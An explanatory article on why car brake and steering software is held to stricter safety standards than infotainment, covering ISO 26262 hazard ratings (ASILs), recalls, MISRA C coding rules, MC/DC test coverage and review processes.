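# Software defects in cars: why brake code and infotainment are held to different standards

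## What software does a car contain, and which parts can hurt someone?

In August 2026 Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Jeep and Ram, recalled 955,000 vehicles worldwide because their radio software could stop the rearview camera image from appearing, according to Reuters' *Stellantis recalls 955,000 vehicles because radio software may disrupt rear-view camera* (2026).

Automotive software runs on computers inside the car called electronic control units, or ECUs. One ECU may control only the brakes, while another runs the radio, maps and camera display. Defects in some of this software can injure people, but in most of the rest they are only annoying. Engineers and regulators tolerate far more defects in this second group than in the software for brakes, steering or airbags.

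*Foundations of Automotive Software* (Arthur, Becker and colleagues, 2022), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, traces the growth of code in cars. Cars of the 1950s and 1960s had no control units and no code. By 2015 a car had about 100 units and roughly on the order of 100 million lines of code. Carmakers first adopted electronic controls to meet emissions and fuel economy rules. Cheaper processors then let them add comfort, entertainment and safety functions, and replace mechanical linkages with computer-controlled electric motors. Some newer cars run these functions on fewer, larger computers, so the number of units is no longer a good guide to how much software a car has.

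### Control firmware, infotainment and feedback-loop software

Firmware is the software built into a control unit. Control firmware runs the brakes, steering, airbags and other systems that govern how the car moves or protect the people inside. Arthur and colleagues separate active safety systems, such as antilock brakes, which work to prevent a crash, from passive ones, such as airbags, which act only once a crash happens. Either kind can do harm by acting when it shouldn't, as when an airbag fires though nothing has hit the car, or by failing to act when the driver needs it. Stellantis recalled some 2026 Grand Wagoneer SUVs because, as CBT News reported, faulty brake software could disable electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The driver would notice little difference on a dry, straight road, but on ice the car could slide out of its lane.

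Infotainment covers the screen, radio, navigation, phone connection and apps, and the software that runs them. It failed in some Rivian electric vehicles in November 2023, along with the main instrument display, after the American company sent out the wrong version of an over-the-air update (new software delivered wirelessly). Popular Science's *The EV industry faces a core challenge* quotes Rivian's head of software engineering, who blamed a "fat finger" for the release of a build with the wrong security certificates. Rivian cancelled the rollout and warned that some cars might need a physical repair.

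Infotainment is treated more leniently only because a dead screen does not steer the car or apply its brakes. But the screen may also show things that drivers rely on, such as the speed or the view behind the car. In 2014, NHTSA decided to require rearview cameras in all new light vehicles by 2018. Reuters reports that the agency put the toll of backover crashes, in which a reversing vehicle hits someone, at an average of 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year in the United States. About 30 percent of those killed were children aged five or younger. The program that plays music may also display the rearview image, so the danger of a defect depends on the function it affects rather than on whether the system is called infotainment.

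Feedback-loop software sends data from cars to the maker and returns an update, a retrained driver-assistance model or a driving score based on that data. The driving score is the simplest case. The car logs its speed and every hard stop and sends the log to the maker over the mobile network. A program on the maker's servers calculates the score from the log, and the driver sees it on a phone.

Here "feedback-loop software" means only software whose loop runs from the car to the maker and back, which may take days or months. Control engineers have used "feedback loop" for much longer to mean something else, and antilock braking is one of their standard examples. Sensors measure how fast each wheel turns. If one wheel slows so sharply that it is about to lock, the controller eases the brake pressure on it, then restores the pressure once the sensors detect that the wheel has sped up again.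 This happens many times a second and entirely within the car, so antilock braking belongs with the control firmware.

In the data loop, collecting data mostly raises questions of privacy, but the updates sent back can hurt someone because they may contain new code for the parts that control the car's movement. Popular Science notes that Tesla has used over-the-air updates to correct faults ranging from a wrongly sized brake warning to problems in the driving-assistance system. A coding mistake in an update to the brake controller is as dangerous as the same mistake in the original version, and it can arrive in cars that worked properly the day before.

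### Fault, failure and hazard

People usually call all of these problems bugs. Safety engineers use separate terms for the mistake in the code, its effect on the car and the danger on the road, and much of the difference in how they treat brakes and radios depends on these distinctions.

A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a wrong line in a program, that can make part of a system fail. A failure occurs when that part stops doing its job. A hazard is a possible source of harm that the failure creates. For example, a programmer might make a mistake in the code that switches the screen to the rear camera. This fault may have no effect for months. The failure occurs when the driver selects reverse and no picture appears. The hazard is a car backing up without the view its driver expects, and it leads to an injury only if somebody is standing behind the car and the driver does not see them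 in the mirrors.

ISO 26262, the standard that car engineers use to prevent harm from malfunctioning electronics and software, sets out this chain. Its volume of guidelines, Part 10 of the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adds a step between fault and failure called the error, which is roughly a wrong value or state inside the running system before anyone outside can notice it. It also treats the chain as nested, so a failure in one part can be a fault in the larger system. If a small program reports the wrong wheel speed, that program has failed, but for the braking system as a whole the wrong speed is a fault, and good design may still catch it before the brakes misbehave.

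Hardware and software faults can cause the same failure. A driver looking at a blank rearview camera screen, for example, can't tell which kind of fault caused it. In May 2025 Ford recalled over 160,000 vehicles because loose circuit board connectors could disturb the rearview camera, and a month later it recalled another 200,000 for camera display problems, including a blank screen, that it traced to software, as WardsAuto reported.

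Most failures never become hazards. A radio that loses a station has failed, but it endangers nobody. ISO counts a failure as a hazard only when the surroundings allow it to contribute to an accident. Sudden jerks would be a nuisance in an empty parking lot, but they are a hazard when a car is starting to cross an intersection, which is the example ISO gives.

A weakness of this scheme is that software can be dangerous without any fault in the code, so counting bugs misses part of the danger. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, notes that ISO 26262 ties a hazard to malfunction, meaning behavior that departs from what the designers intended. The US military's system safety standard has a wider definition, which covers any condition that could lead to injury or damage. The difference matters when every part works as designed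 and the result is still unsafe. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a set distance to the car ahead, but on a tightly curved exit ramp its radar may stop detecting that car, and the system may not slow down in time, though nothing in it has broken. Drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Van Eikema Hommes adds that most software-related accidents come from incomplete or mistaken requirements and relatively few from coding errors. ISO has since published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

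### Why a coding mistake exists in every copy

Parts wear out one at a time. A wheel sensor may corrode after six winters in one car and last the life of another. Engineers call such failures random because nobody can predict which unit will fail, although testing many units gives a good estimate of how many will.

Software does not wear out, but the maker loads the same file into every car of a given model and version, so a mistake in the file is in all of them from the start. ISO calls this a systematic fault, one that comes from the design or the specification. All software faults are systematic, and so are some hardware faults, such as a mistake in a circuit's design. In the radio recall, FCA US, the American arm of Stellantis, estimated that all 844,027 US vehicles had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V531* (2026). The camera may have failed in only a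 few of them, because a systematic fault has no effect until the right conditions occur together, perhaps an unusual order of events as the car starts up. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

Loose connectors like Ford's fall somewhere in between. One poor assembly step can affect thousands of cars, but each connector comes loose at a different time.

This makes it hard to show that software is safe. An engineer can run a thousand sensors until they break and calculate a failure rate per hour, but testing a thousand copies of one program on the same inputs is no better than testing one copy. Van Eikema Hommes cites the aviation software guideline DO-178C for the same conclusion, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware failures.

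Duplicating hardware also protects less against software defects. ISO's airbag example has two independent accelerometers, mounted in different orientations, and two independent firing circuits, and the airbag deploys only if both circuits close. If one sensor breaks and falsely signals a crash, the other circuit stays open and the airbag doesn't deploy. But if the same program controls both circuits and its crash threshold is too low, both can close when there is no crash. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and duplicating the hardware doesn't prevent it.

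On the other hand, one software correction can repair every car, while a mechanic has to fix corroded sensors one car at a time. The Rivian episode showed that one mistake in distributing a correction can spread just as widely.

### The organizations involved

A handful of bodies share the work of building this software, writing rules for it and checking it:

- The carmaker designs the vehicle, combines the parts and answers for the finished product, including the code it bought from others.
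- Suppliers build many of the control units and write much of their software; Harman Becker, for instance, supplied the radios in the 2026 Stellantis recall, while Ford has been moving its infotainment software in-house.
- ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 26262, which a subcommittee of its technical committee on road vehicles wrote.
- In the United States NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are binding performance rules for new vehicles, and investigates safety defects.
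- Elsewhere the rules mostly come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, and national approval authorities in Europe and many other places apply them by approving each vehicle type before sale.

### ISO 26262 is voluntary

ISO 26262 is an industry standard that companies choose to follow. Van Eikema Hommes notes that it has no certification requirement, so a car can be sold without its safety software passing an official ISO 26262 test. A company that follows the standard collects the documents from each step of development into a "safety case", an organized body of evidence that it did the work. The standard also calls for independent reviews of the more critical functions. No government issues a general certificate for car software, but private testing firms sell certificates of conformity for particular components or development processes,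 which is probably one reason people often assume that an official test is required.

In the US, carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles or their software in advance. The standards mostly set tests for what a vehicle or one of its systems must do, and a car can pass them whatever process produced its code. Under the UN rules, an authority does approve the vehicle type beforehand, and it looks at braking and steering systems and at how the maker manages software updates. But it approves the vehicle and its systems against particular regulations and does not certify that the software as a whole is sound. Even in aviation, where official scrutiny is much heavier, authorities approve software only as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it.

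Although ISO 26262 is voluntary, Arthur and colleagues report that by 2012 all European carmakers, and many others, were using it to some degree. US makers resisted at first but later accepted it, largely because they worried about legal liability. Adoption within companies was slower than this suggests. One industry expert told Arthur and colleagues that, as of 2019, their own organization was only about 40 percent compliant, within a few of its product lines. One person's dated estimate cannot represent the whole industry, but it does show that a company could be selling cars years after the standard appeared with much of the work still undone, without breaking any law.

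## How do engineers decide that a function is safety-critical?

A company that follows ISO 26262 does a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in a project, when engineers know what a function should do but not which chips or code will do it. They work out how the function could fail and who could get hurt, then give each danger one of five labels. Four are Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The fifth, QM (quality management), means the company's ordinary quality control is enough. A function is usually called safety-critical if at least one of its dangers has an ASIL.

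### From a function to a hazardous event

Engineers begin by writing a definition of the function. Automatic emergency braking, for example, monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is close. The definition covers what the function does, which parts of the car it uses and where it meets other systems. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers evaluate the system without its internal safety mechanisms, so the definition leaves out any backups. Otherwise a team could plan a backup, rate the danger as small because of it, and then use the low rating to justify building the backup carelessly.

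Next, the engineers list the ways the function could go wrong. Many teams work through a set of prompts, such as "not at all", "too much", "too late" and "when not wanted". An emergency braking system could fail to brake for a stopped truck, brake too weakly to avoid it, or brake hard on an empty road.

Engineers don't rate a malfunction by itself, because its danger depends on the driving situation. They first combine the two into what ISO calls a hazardous event. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 hazardous events from industrial safety projects, which show how finely engineers divide driving situations. All the events involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but they differ in the maneuver, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds, and who else is nearby and where.

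### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers then rate each hazardous event on three scales. The table follows the definitions that *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell et al., 2017) takes from the standard.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
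| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

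Severity covers harm to anyone, including cyclists and pedestrians. Controllability is the chance that the driver or others at risk can prevent the harm once the malfunction has begun. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers should assume an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training.

Exposure is the chance that the car is in the situation being analyzed, for instance on a highway with traffic close behind. Newcomers often mistake it for the chance that the software fails, but none of the three ratings measures how likely the fault is. Engineers assume that the malfunction happens, which suits software because coding mistakes have no failure rate to measure.

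ISO 26262 contains a table that converts the three ratings into a level. *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives a shortcut that produces the same answers, which is to add the numbers up:

- 10 is ASIL D
- 9 is ASIL C
- 8 is ASIL B
- 7 is ASIL A
- 6 or less is QM

The shortcut works only if no rating is zero, because a zero on any scale means the event gets no ASIL, whatever the other two ratings are. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives D, three give C and half give QM.

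### The level belongs to the hazard and passes down to the code

For every hazardous event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, a short statement of what the car must prevent. For emergency braking, one goal might be that the car never brakes hard without a reason. The goal takes the level of the event it covers, or the highest level if it covers several. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers then derive detailed safety requirements from the goal, and these requirements inherit its level. Developers must therefore use the stricter ASIL D methods for any software that has to meet an ASIL D requirement.

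Engineers don't rate a program by its size, its complexity or the department that wrote it. A car's brakes can also have more than one level. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade found that such a system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D, while high decelerations generally get lower levels. The likely reason is exposure, because drivers slow down gently on every trip but rarely brake at full force.

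A part can therefore move to a higher level even if its code stays the same. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that some systems will move up because human drivers are less available to step in as automation increases. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), suppliers already face stringent requirements for components that contribute nothing to automated driving when a carmaker installs them in a car that has it, although the components' functions and ways of failing are the same as before. The paper criticizes the usual way of classifying risk for taking no account of driving automation.

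### Three functions, rated

The ratings below are illustrative. A real team would write down its reasons for each and consider many more situations.

If a car traveling at 120 km/h on a highway unintentionally brakes at full force, the car behind may hit it. With a gap of one second and a driver who takes a second and a half to react, the second car will hit the first unless it can brake harder. People may die, so severity is S3. Most drivers use highways often enough for exposure to be E4. The driver of the braking car can do little, and many drivers behind will not stop in time, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which is ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also rates some types of unwanted braking and accidental airbag deployment as ASIL D.

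If the radio goes silent, nobody gets hurt, so the severity is S0. That makes the event QM regardless of the other two ratings. Engineers would have to rate other audio malfunctions separately, such as the volume jumping to maximum at 120 km/h, which could startle the driver.

If the rearview screen stays dark when the driver selects reverse, the car could back over a child, so severity is S3 even at walking pace. Most drivers can look in the mirrors, turn around or get out and check, but the mirrors may not show a small child close to the bumper. A reasonable guess for controllability is C2, which means at least 90 percent of people can avoid harm.

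Exposure is harder to rate because the standard allows engineers to estimate it in two ways. They can count how often the situation occurs, as in the table above, or estimate its share of driving time. Under the second method, less than 1 percent is E2, 1 to 10 percent is E3 and more than 10 percent is E4. Drivers reverse on almost every trip, so the rating by frequency is E4. A driver who spends an hour a day on the road and half a minute of it in reverse is reversing for about 0.8 percent of the time, so the rating by duration is E2.

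| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for no reason on a highway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Music stops | 0 | not needed | not needed | – | QM |
| Rearview image blank, counting how often drivers reverse | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Rearview image blank, counting time spent in reverse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |

The same dark screen can be rated ASIL C or ASIL A, depending on how the engineers count. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives the loss of a front or rear camera image as a typical case of ASIL B, the level between them.

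Frequency is the better measure of exposure if the fault can already be present and becomes dangerous as soon as the driver enters the situation, because every entry is a chance of harm. Duration is better if the failure has to happen during the situation, because a short situation leaves little time for it. A software fault that blocks the image each time the driver selects reverse fits the frequency case, which favors ASIL C. An image that freezes at a random moment in the drive fits the duration case, unless it stays frozen until the driver next reverses. At this early stage, though, the engineers don't know which fault their software will have.

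### How much do the raters disagree?

Khastgir and colleagues tested the method with twelve practitioners from North America and Europe, eight of whom had taken part in international ISO 26262 committee discussions. They split the practitioners into three groups, and each group rated the same two hazardous events for a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked without reason. The groups worked in four rounds of 25 minutes, and some members changed groups after the first and third rounds.

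In the first round, the three groups each gave the collision a different level (A, B and C), and they also disagreed about the braking (QM, A and B). After the first reshuffle, two groups put the collision at C and the third put it at QM, three levels lower. The two groups at C would have applied some of the strictest methods in the standard, and the third would have applied none of them.

Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to measurable things such as speed, distance and time to collision. The groups still gave three different levels to each event. In the last round all three agreed on ASIL A for the braking, but their levels for the collision were still up to two apart. The agreement on braking was partly luck, because one group rated its severity higher than the other two did and reached the same level through a different combination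 of ratings. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they thought everyone would choose E4, but for the collision, exposure varied more than severity or controllability.

The groups attributed their differences to training and experience, to cultural differences in how people judge severity and exposure, and to their initial assumptions. These explanations are believable, but the test probably exaggerates the problem. It had only twelve participants, and they knew much less about the pod than a project team knows about its own car. The pod also had no steering wheel or pedals, so it was an odd subject for a method that relies on what a driver can do.

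Wu and colleagues report much better agreement. Two functional safety engineers independently reviewed each of their 3,000 cases and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But the reviewers had trained together on the definitions and the difficult cases, they were checking analyses that others had done, and every case involved the same malfunction. Agreement in ordinary practice is probably somewhere between the levels found in the two studies.

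Wu and colleagues also describe a car that produces unwanted drive force while slowing down at a city intersection, at 40 km/h, with someone crossing 33 meters ahead. The engineers rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B, because the distance gave the driver a realistic chance to avoid the person. A language model rated the event uncontrollable, and that one difference raised it to ASIL D. The nine models in the study wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but rated them poorly. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives every level equal weight, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 0.261, against 0.171 for a few fixed rules. Stronger models have come out since. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly marked 41 percent of the ASIL A, B and C events as QM, up from about 15 percent.

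### Is the scale itself sound?

Some critics blame the scales more than the raters. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that the border between "a few times per year" and "once a month or more ..." is unclear. A driver who drives in snow eight times a year fits neither class. The paper also notes that switching between frequency and duration can change the score entirely, as it did for the rearview image.

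Its more basic objection is that adding S, E and C has no clear meaning, because they are ordinal ratings, which rank cases without fixing the distance between them. There is a fair answer for two of the scales. The duration classes for exposure go up in steps of roughly ten, and so do the first two classes of controllability, where at most 1 percent and at most 10 percent of people fail to avoid harm. Adding such ranks roughly multiplies the probabilities, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. Severity, however, does not go up in steps of ten. In effect, the table gives the difference between a death and a severe injury the same weight as a tenfold difference in exposure, which is a moral judgment that the sum makes easy to overlook.

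Higher levels also make development more expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" for that reason. They offer no data on how often this changes a rating. The standard, however, tells engineers to classify conservatively. *Deriving a representative variant* applies the same principle to systems that go into several models: engineers should rate the version of the car that could do the most harm. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) calls exposure one of the harder parts of the analysis and warns that the standard's example tables may lead to values that are too high.

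### Shared guidance

The industry's main response is to give engineers common examples. SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, issued its recommended practice J2980, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification*, in 2015 and last revised it in 2023. The 2023 edition contains a method and example results for systems that control a car's motion. The contents list of the 2015 edition includes guidance on classifying severity and worked examples for steering and propulsion. Khastgir and colleagues thought the 2015 edition did not go far enough. It had a table linking severity to speed and type of collision, but they found no guidance on exposure or controllability.

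J2980 covers only collisions that result from motion control. The committee chose this focus because motion-control systems generally have higher ratings. That is a reasonable priority, but it leaves out borderline functions like the rearview image, where two careful teams are most likely to assign different levels.

VDA, the German automotive industry association, publishes *Situation catalog E-Parameter as per ISO 26262-3:2018* (2023), a list of driving situations with exposure ratings that experts assigned using various data sources. Companies that use it don't each have to guess how often drivers meet a given situation. The catalog considers both how long and how often a situation occurs, so engineers still have to decide which measure suits their hazard, and VDA does not claim that the list is complete.

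Shared ratings can also help within a single company. *Unique Methodology to Cluster and Reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"* (Somasundaram and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes engineers who analyze the same function separately for each system that contains it, and end up with inconsistent levels or even conflicting safety goals. Three kinds of power steering, for example, work differently but perform the same function. The paper proposes analyzing each function once and reusing the result in every system. This would save work and remove contradictions, but it would also copy any wrong rating into every system.

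Others want measurements to support the ratings. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers deliberately inject faults, record how the car and the people observing it respond, and file the results with the controllability rating. A reviewer could then check the evidence behind a C2 rating.

Engineers can agree on a rating that is wrong. The rules from the pod experiment assign S0, no injuries, when a vehicle moving at under 11 km/h hits a pedestrian who is almost standing still. Khastgir and colleagues wrote them for the pod, in a shortened form, and did not set out to prove them valid. If a team applied them to a car backing out of a driveway, every member would agree that the severity was S0 and the blank rearview image QM, despite the backover deaths that NHTSA counted.

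### What QM means

QM means that the analysis found no need for the special measures in ISO 26262. The maker still has to specify, review and test the software, track its bugs and fix the ones that matter. Quality managers also analyze risks, using their own methods. In November 2025, VDA published a non-binding recommendation on the subject, *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities*, in its quality management series.

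Loss of music is harmless, but QM also covers some malfunctions that could kill someone. An event with S3, E1 and C2 also adds up to 6, so it gets QM. S3 means the malfunction could kill someone, E1 means most drivers meet the situation less than once a year, and C2 means nine out of ten people could avoid the harm. Under the standard, this combination is rare enough to need no special measures.

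The label also covers only the events that the engineers considered. If nobody thought of the volume jumping to maximum, the audio system is rated QM because that event is missing from the list. The label doesn't override the law either, so the US camera rule applies whatever level the maker's analysis gave the image.

### A distracting screen that works as designed

Touchscreens can cause crashes without any malfunction. Suppose a driver going through three menus to turn down the heat looks at the screen for five seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels nearly 140 meters in that time. Because the screen worked as designed, engineers have no malfunction to list and therefore no hazardous event to rate. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong. If a bug made the same screen flash at full brightness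 at night, engineers would have to rate the hazard.

ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, fills little of this gap. It is intended for functions whose safety depends on reading the surroundings through complex sensors, especially emergency braking and driving automation (ISO, 2022). It includes misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car is steering itself. Both standards largely leave out the case of a driver who searches a menu for the heater while steering by hand.

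## What must safety-critical code go through that infotainment code does not?

A steering column lock stops a thief from turning the wheel of a parked car. If it engaged on a highway, the driver could not steer, so engineers rate that hazard ASIL D. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, uses such a lock as its worked example. The lock is a good example because its software is small but must still meet nearly all of ISO 26262's requirements for code. A program that shows album covers on the center screen is rated QM and has to meet far fewer.

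Part 6 of the standard sets out the steps for software. ISO published the current edition in 2018 and confirmed it in 2024. Developers start with safety requirements, design the overall structure, and then write units, the smallest pieces of code that they can test alone. They then test the units, combine them, test the combination, and check the finished software against the safety requirements. Engineers call this the V model because each design step down one side of the V has a matching test step up the other.

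Much of Part 6 consists of tables of methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the first edition. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, each method is marked for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation for or against). A team that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the choice. The tables have no column for QM.

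The team writing the album-cover code still specifies, reviews and tests it, but decides how thoroughly to do so. ZVEI's definition of QM software requires only a well-defined process, such as one that satisfies Automotive SPICE, an industry scheme for grading software development.

### Requirements that engineers can trace

The lock must not engage while the car is moving. Engineers divide this requirement among parts of the software. One part reads the car's speed from a message sent by another control unit, a second decides whether to lock, and a third operates the switch.

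In ZVEI's example, the engineers ask how the output of each part could be wrong and what would happen then. If the steering lock fails to engage in a parked car, nobody gets hurt, so they do nothing about it. If the speed reads zero while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the steering could lock, so they require the software to report a speed of zero only if the message has passed a checksum, which reveals corrupted data, and a sequence counter, which reveals missing or repeated messages. No such check would catch an error in the parts that decide whether to lock the steering and operate the switch, so the engineers keep those parts small and develop them with ASIL D methods.

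The analysis uses no probabilities. According to ZVEI, a software fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't, and if it does, the engineers need a measure against it. The engineers also find that the speed signal must arrive with ASIL D quality. They can't ensure this themselves, so they pass the requirement on to the people responsible for the wider system.

Engineers link each requirement to the safety goal behind it, the code that fulfills it and the tests that check it. They can follow these links in both directions to find requirements without tests and code without requirements, both of which are problems. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) states that developers must remove unspecified features from safety-critical software. ZVEI describes an exception for bought-in components, which may keep functions that a particular car doesn't need if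 the company makes sure that nothing uses them.

An infotainment team probably tracks its requirements too, but it has no safety goal to trace them to. A half-finished playlist feature can remain in the released software for years behind a hidden menu.

### Coding rules and proofs

Developers write much of a car's control software in C, a fast language that lets them make dangerous mistakes without warning, such as writing past the end of a list into memory that belongs to another function. The MISRA C guidelines restrict them to a safer part of the language. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* traces the guidelines to Ford and Land Rover, which discovered that they were each writing their own rules for C in cars. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one in March 2025.

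*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidelines as either rules, which a program can check by examining the code, or directives, which may require more, such as documents showing how the code relates to its requirements. Each guideline is also mandatory, required or advisory. Developers may never break a mandatory guideline, may depart from a required one only with a justification, and should treat an advisory one as good practice.

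One directive is to avoid dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests more memory as it runs. In a brake controller, such a request might fail or take too long while the car is braking. Media players make these requests routinely, because their developers can't know in advance how many songs will be on a driver's phone.

Developers check for violations with static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. ZVEI suggests running a MISRA checker automatically each time a developer submits code. Infotainment developers use static analysis too, but they choose the rules and can switch off warnings they dislike.

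A stricter programming language can enforce some of these rules. *MISRust* (2026) compares the 179 guidelines of MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C, with Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Code in the safe part of Rust satisfies 89 of them automatically.

Amilon and colleagues, who work at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the truck maker Scania, go further and prove that code is correct. A developer writes a contract for each function. A timer's contract, for example, might state that its value must stay between a minimum and a maximum. A tool tries to prove mathematically that the code meets the contract for every possible input, which no set of tests could do. But code can meet its contract and still do something forbidden, such as calling a function in another part of the system. The researchers added 17 rules about what a module may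 call and which data it may touch, and built a checker for some of them. They had two language models write code for modules from Scania trucks, and the results passed every check. These checks matter because carmakers increasingly receive code that their own experienced engineers didn't write.

### Tests, and how much of the code they reach

Testers take their test cases from the requirements, since only the requirements define the correct result. Then they measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run.

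Suppose the lock may engage only if (A and B) or C is true. The conditions here are invented for illustration:

- A: the speed message has passed its checks
- B: the message gives a speed of zero
- C: a separate sensor confirms that the transmission is locked in park

Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, so one test in which the lock engages is enough. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways, so it also needs a test in which the lock stays open. Setting all three conditions to true and then all three to false would bring both measures to 100 percent.

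If the programmer typed "A or B" instead of "A and B", both tests would still pass, but the steering could lock at 100 km/h because a valid speed message alone would be enough to allow it.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | May the lock engage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
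| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. Test 3 catches the typing mistake, because the faulty code would allow the lock to engage. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so three conditions need at least four tests, and ten conditions need at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

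Nellis and colleagues list the coverage measures that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 recommends at each level. The 2018 edition kept these recommendations.

| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every function runs | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
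| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

The standard recommends statement coverage less strongly at the higher safety levels, presumably because full branch coverage already includes it. It does not recommend any coverage measure for the album-cover program.

*SmartUnit* (2018) reports that engineers spend a great deal of time designing MC/DC tests by hand because decisions in real code have complicated logic. Nellis and colleagues built a tool that finds inputs for code that the tests have missed, but an engineer still has to work out why they missed it. Somebody may have forgotten a test, the requirement may be vague, or the code may do something that nobody asked for. Someone also has to work out the expected results, because without them the tests would not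 show whether the code is correct, even at 100 percent coverage.

Ordinary tests never run some code, such as the code that rejects bad speed messages, because the messages in a healthy car pass their checksum. Testers therefore inject faults. They corrupt a message, resend an old one or stop sending them, and check that the steering stays unlocked. An infotainment tester might unplug the phone in the middle of a song to see what happens, but ISO 26262 doesn't call for that test.

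Full coverage still doesn't show that the code is right. Suppose the programmer had replaced the "or" before C with an "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one side is true. The code would pass all four tests in the table, with full MC/DC coverage, but fail when A, B and C are all true, as they are in any normally parked car. A tester working from the requirements would try that case first, so coverage is best used to find gaps in requirements-based tests rather than to choose the tests.

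### Who checks the tools and the people

Developers rely on tools that can produce wrong results. A code generator that turns diagrams into C might translate a correct design wrongly, and a static checker might miss an error it is meant to detect. Part 8 of ISO 26262 addresses these risks under "confidence in the use of software tools."

According to ZVEI, a team first considers whether a malfunction of a software tool could put an error into safety-related software or fail to reveal one, and then how likely the other steps are to catch the error. Together these give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A code generator is at level 3 if nobody checks its output, but at level 1, with no further evidence needed, if developers fully verify the generated code with tests, reviews and static analysis. A static checker is at level 3 if it looks for a type of error that no other test would find.

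For levels 2 and 3, the team must qualify the tool by testing it, showing that it has worked well in earlier projects, examining how its maker developed it, or choosing one whose maker followed a safety standard. The album-cover team can use any compiler without qualifying it.

People check the work in three rounds. Reviewers, usually colleagues on the same project, examine the requirements, design, code and test results. Auditors, often from the quality department, check whether the company follows its own process. A safety assessor then judges whether the product is safe enough and recommends whether to accept it. At ASIL D, the assessor may work for the same company but must be independent of the department that built the system in management, resources and release authority. ZVEI notes that there is no established qualification for assessors, so the industry relies on their experience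 and reputation.

In the review of safety standards for NHTSA, Van Eikema Hommes doubts that independence works as well in practice. Someone truly independent may know too little about the design to notice what is missing, and the developers will present the evidence that supports them. Van Eikema Hommes suggests that making the engineering team responsible for good practice at every stage may be more effective. A company could do both, and the lock example is a reason to, since the people who thought of the corrupted speed message had to understand the system well.

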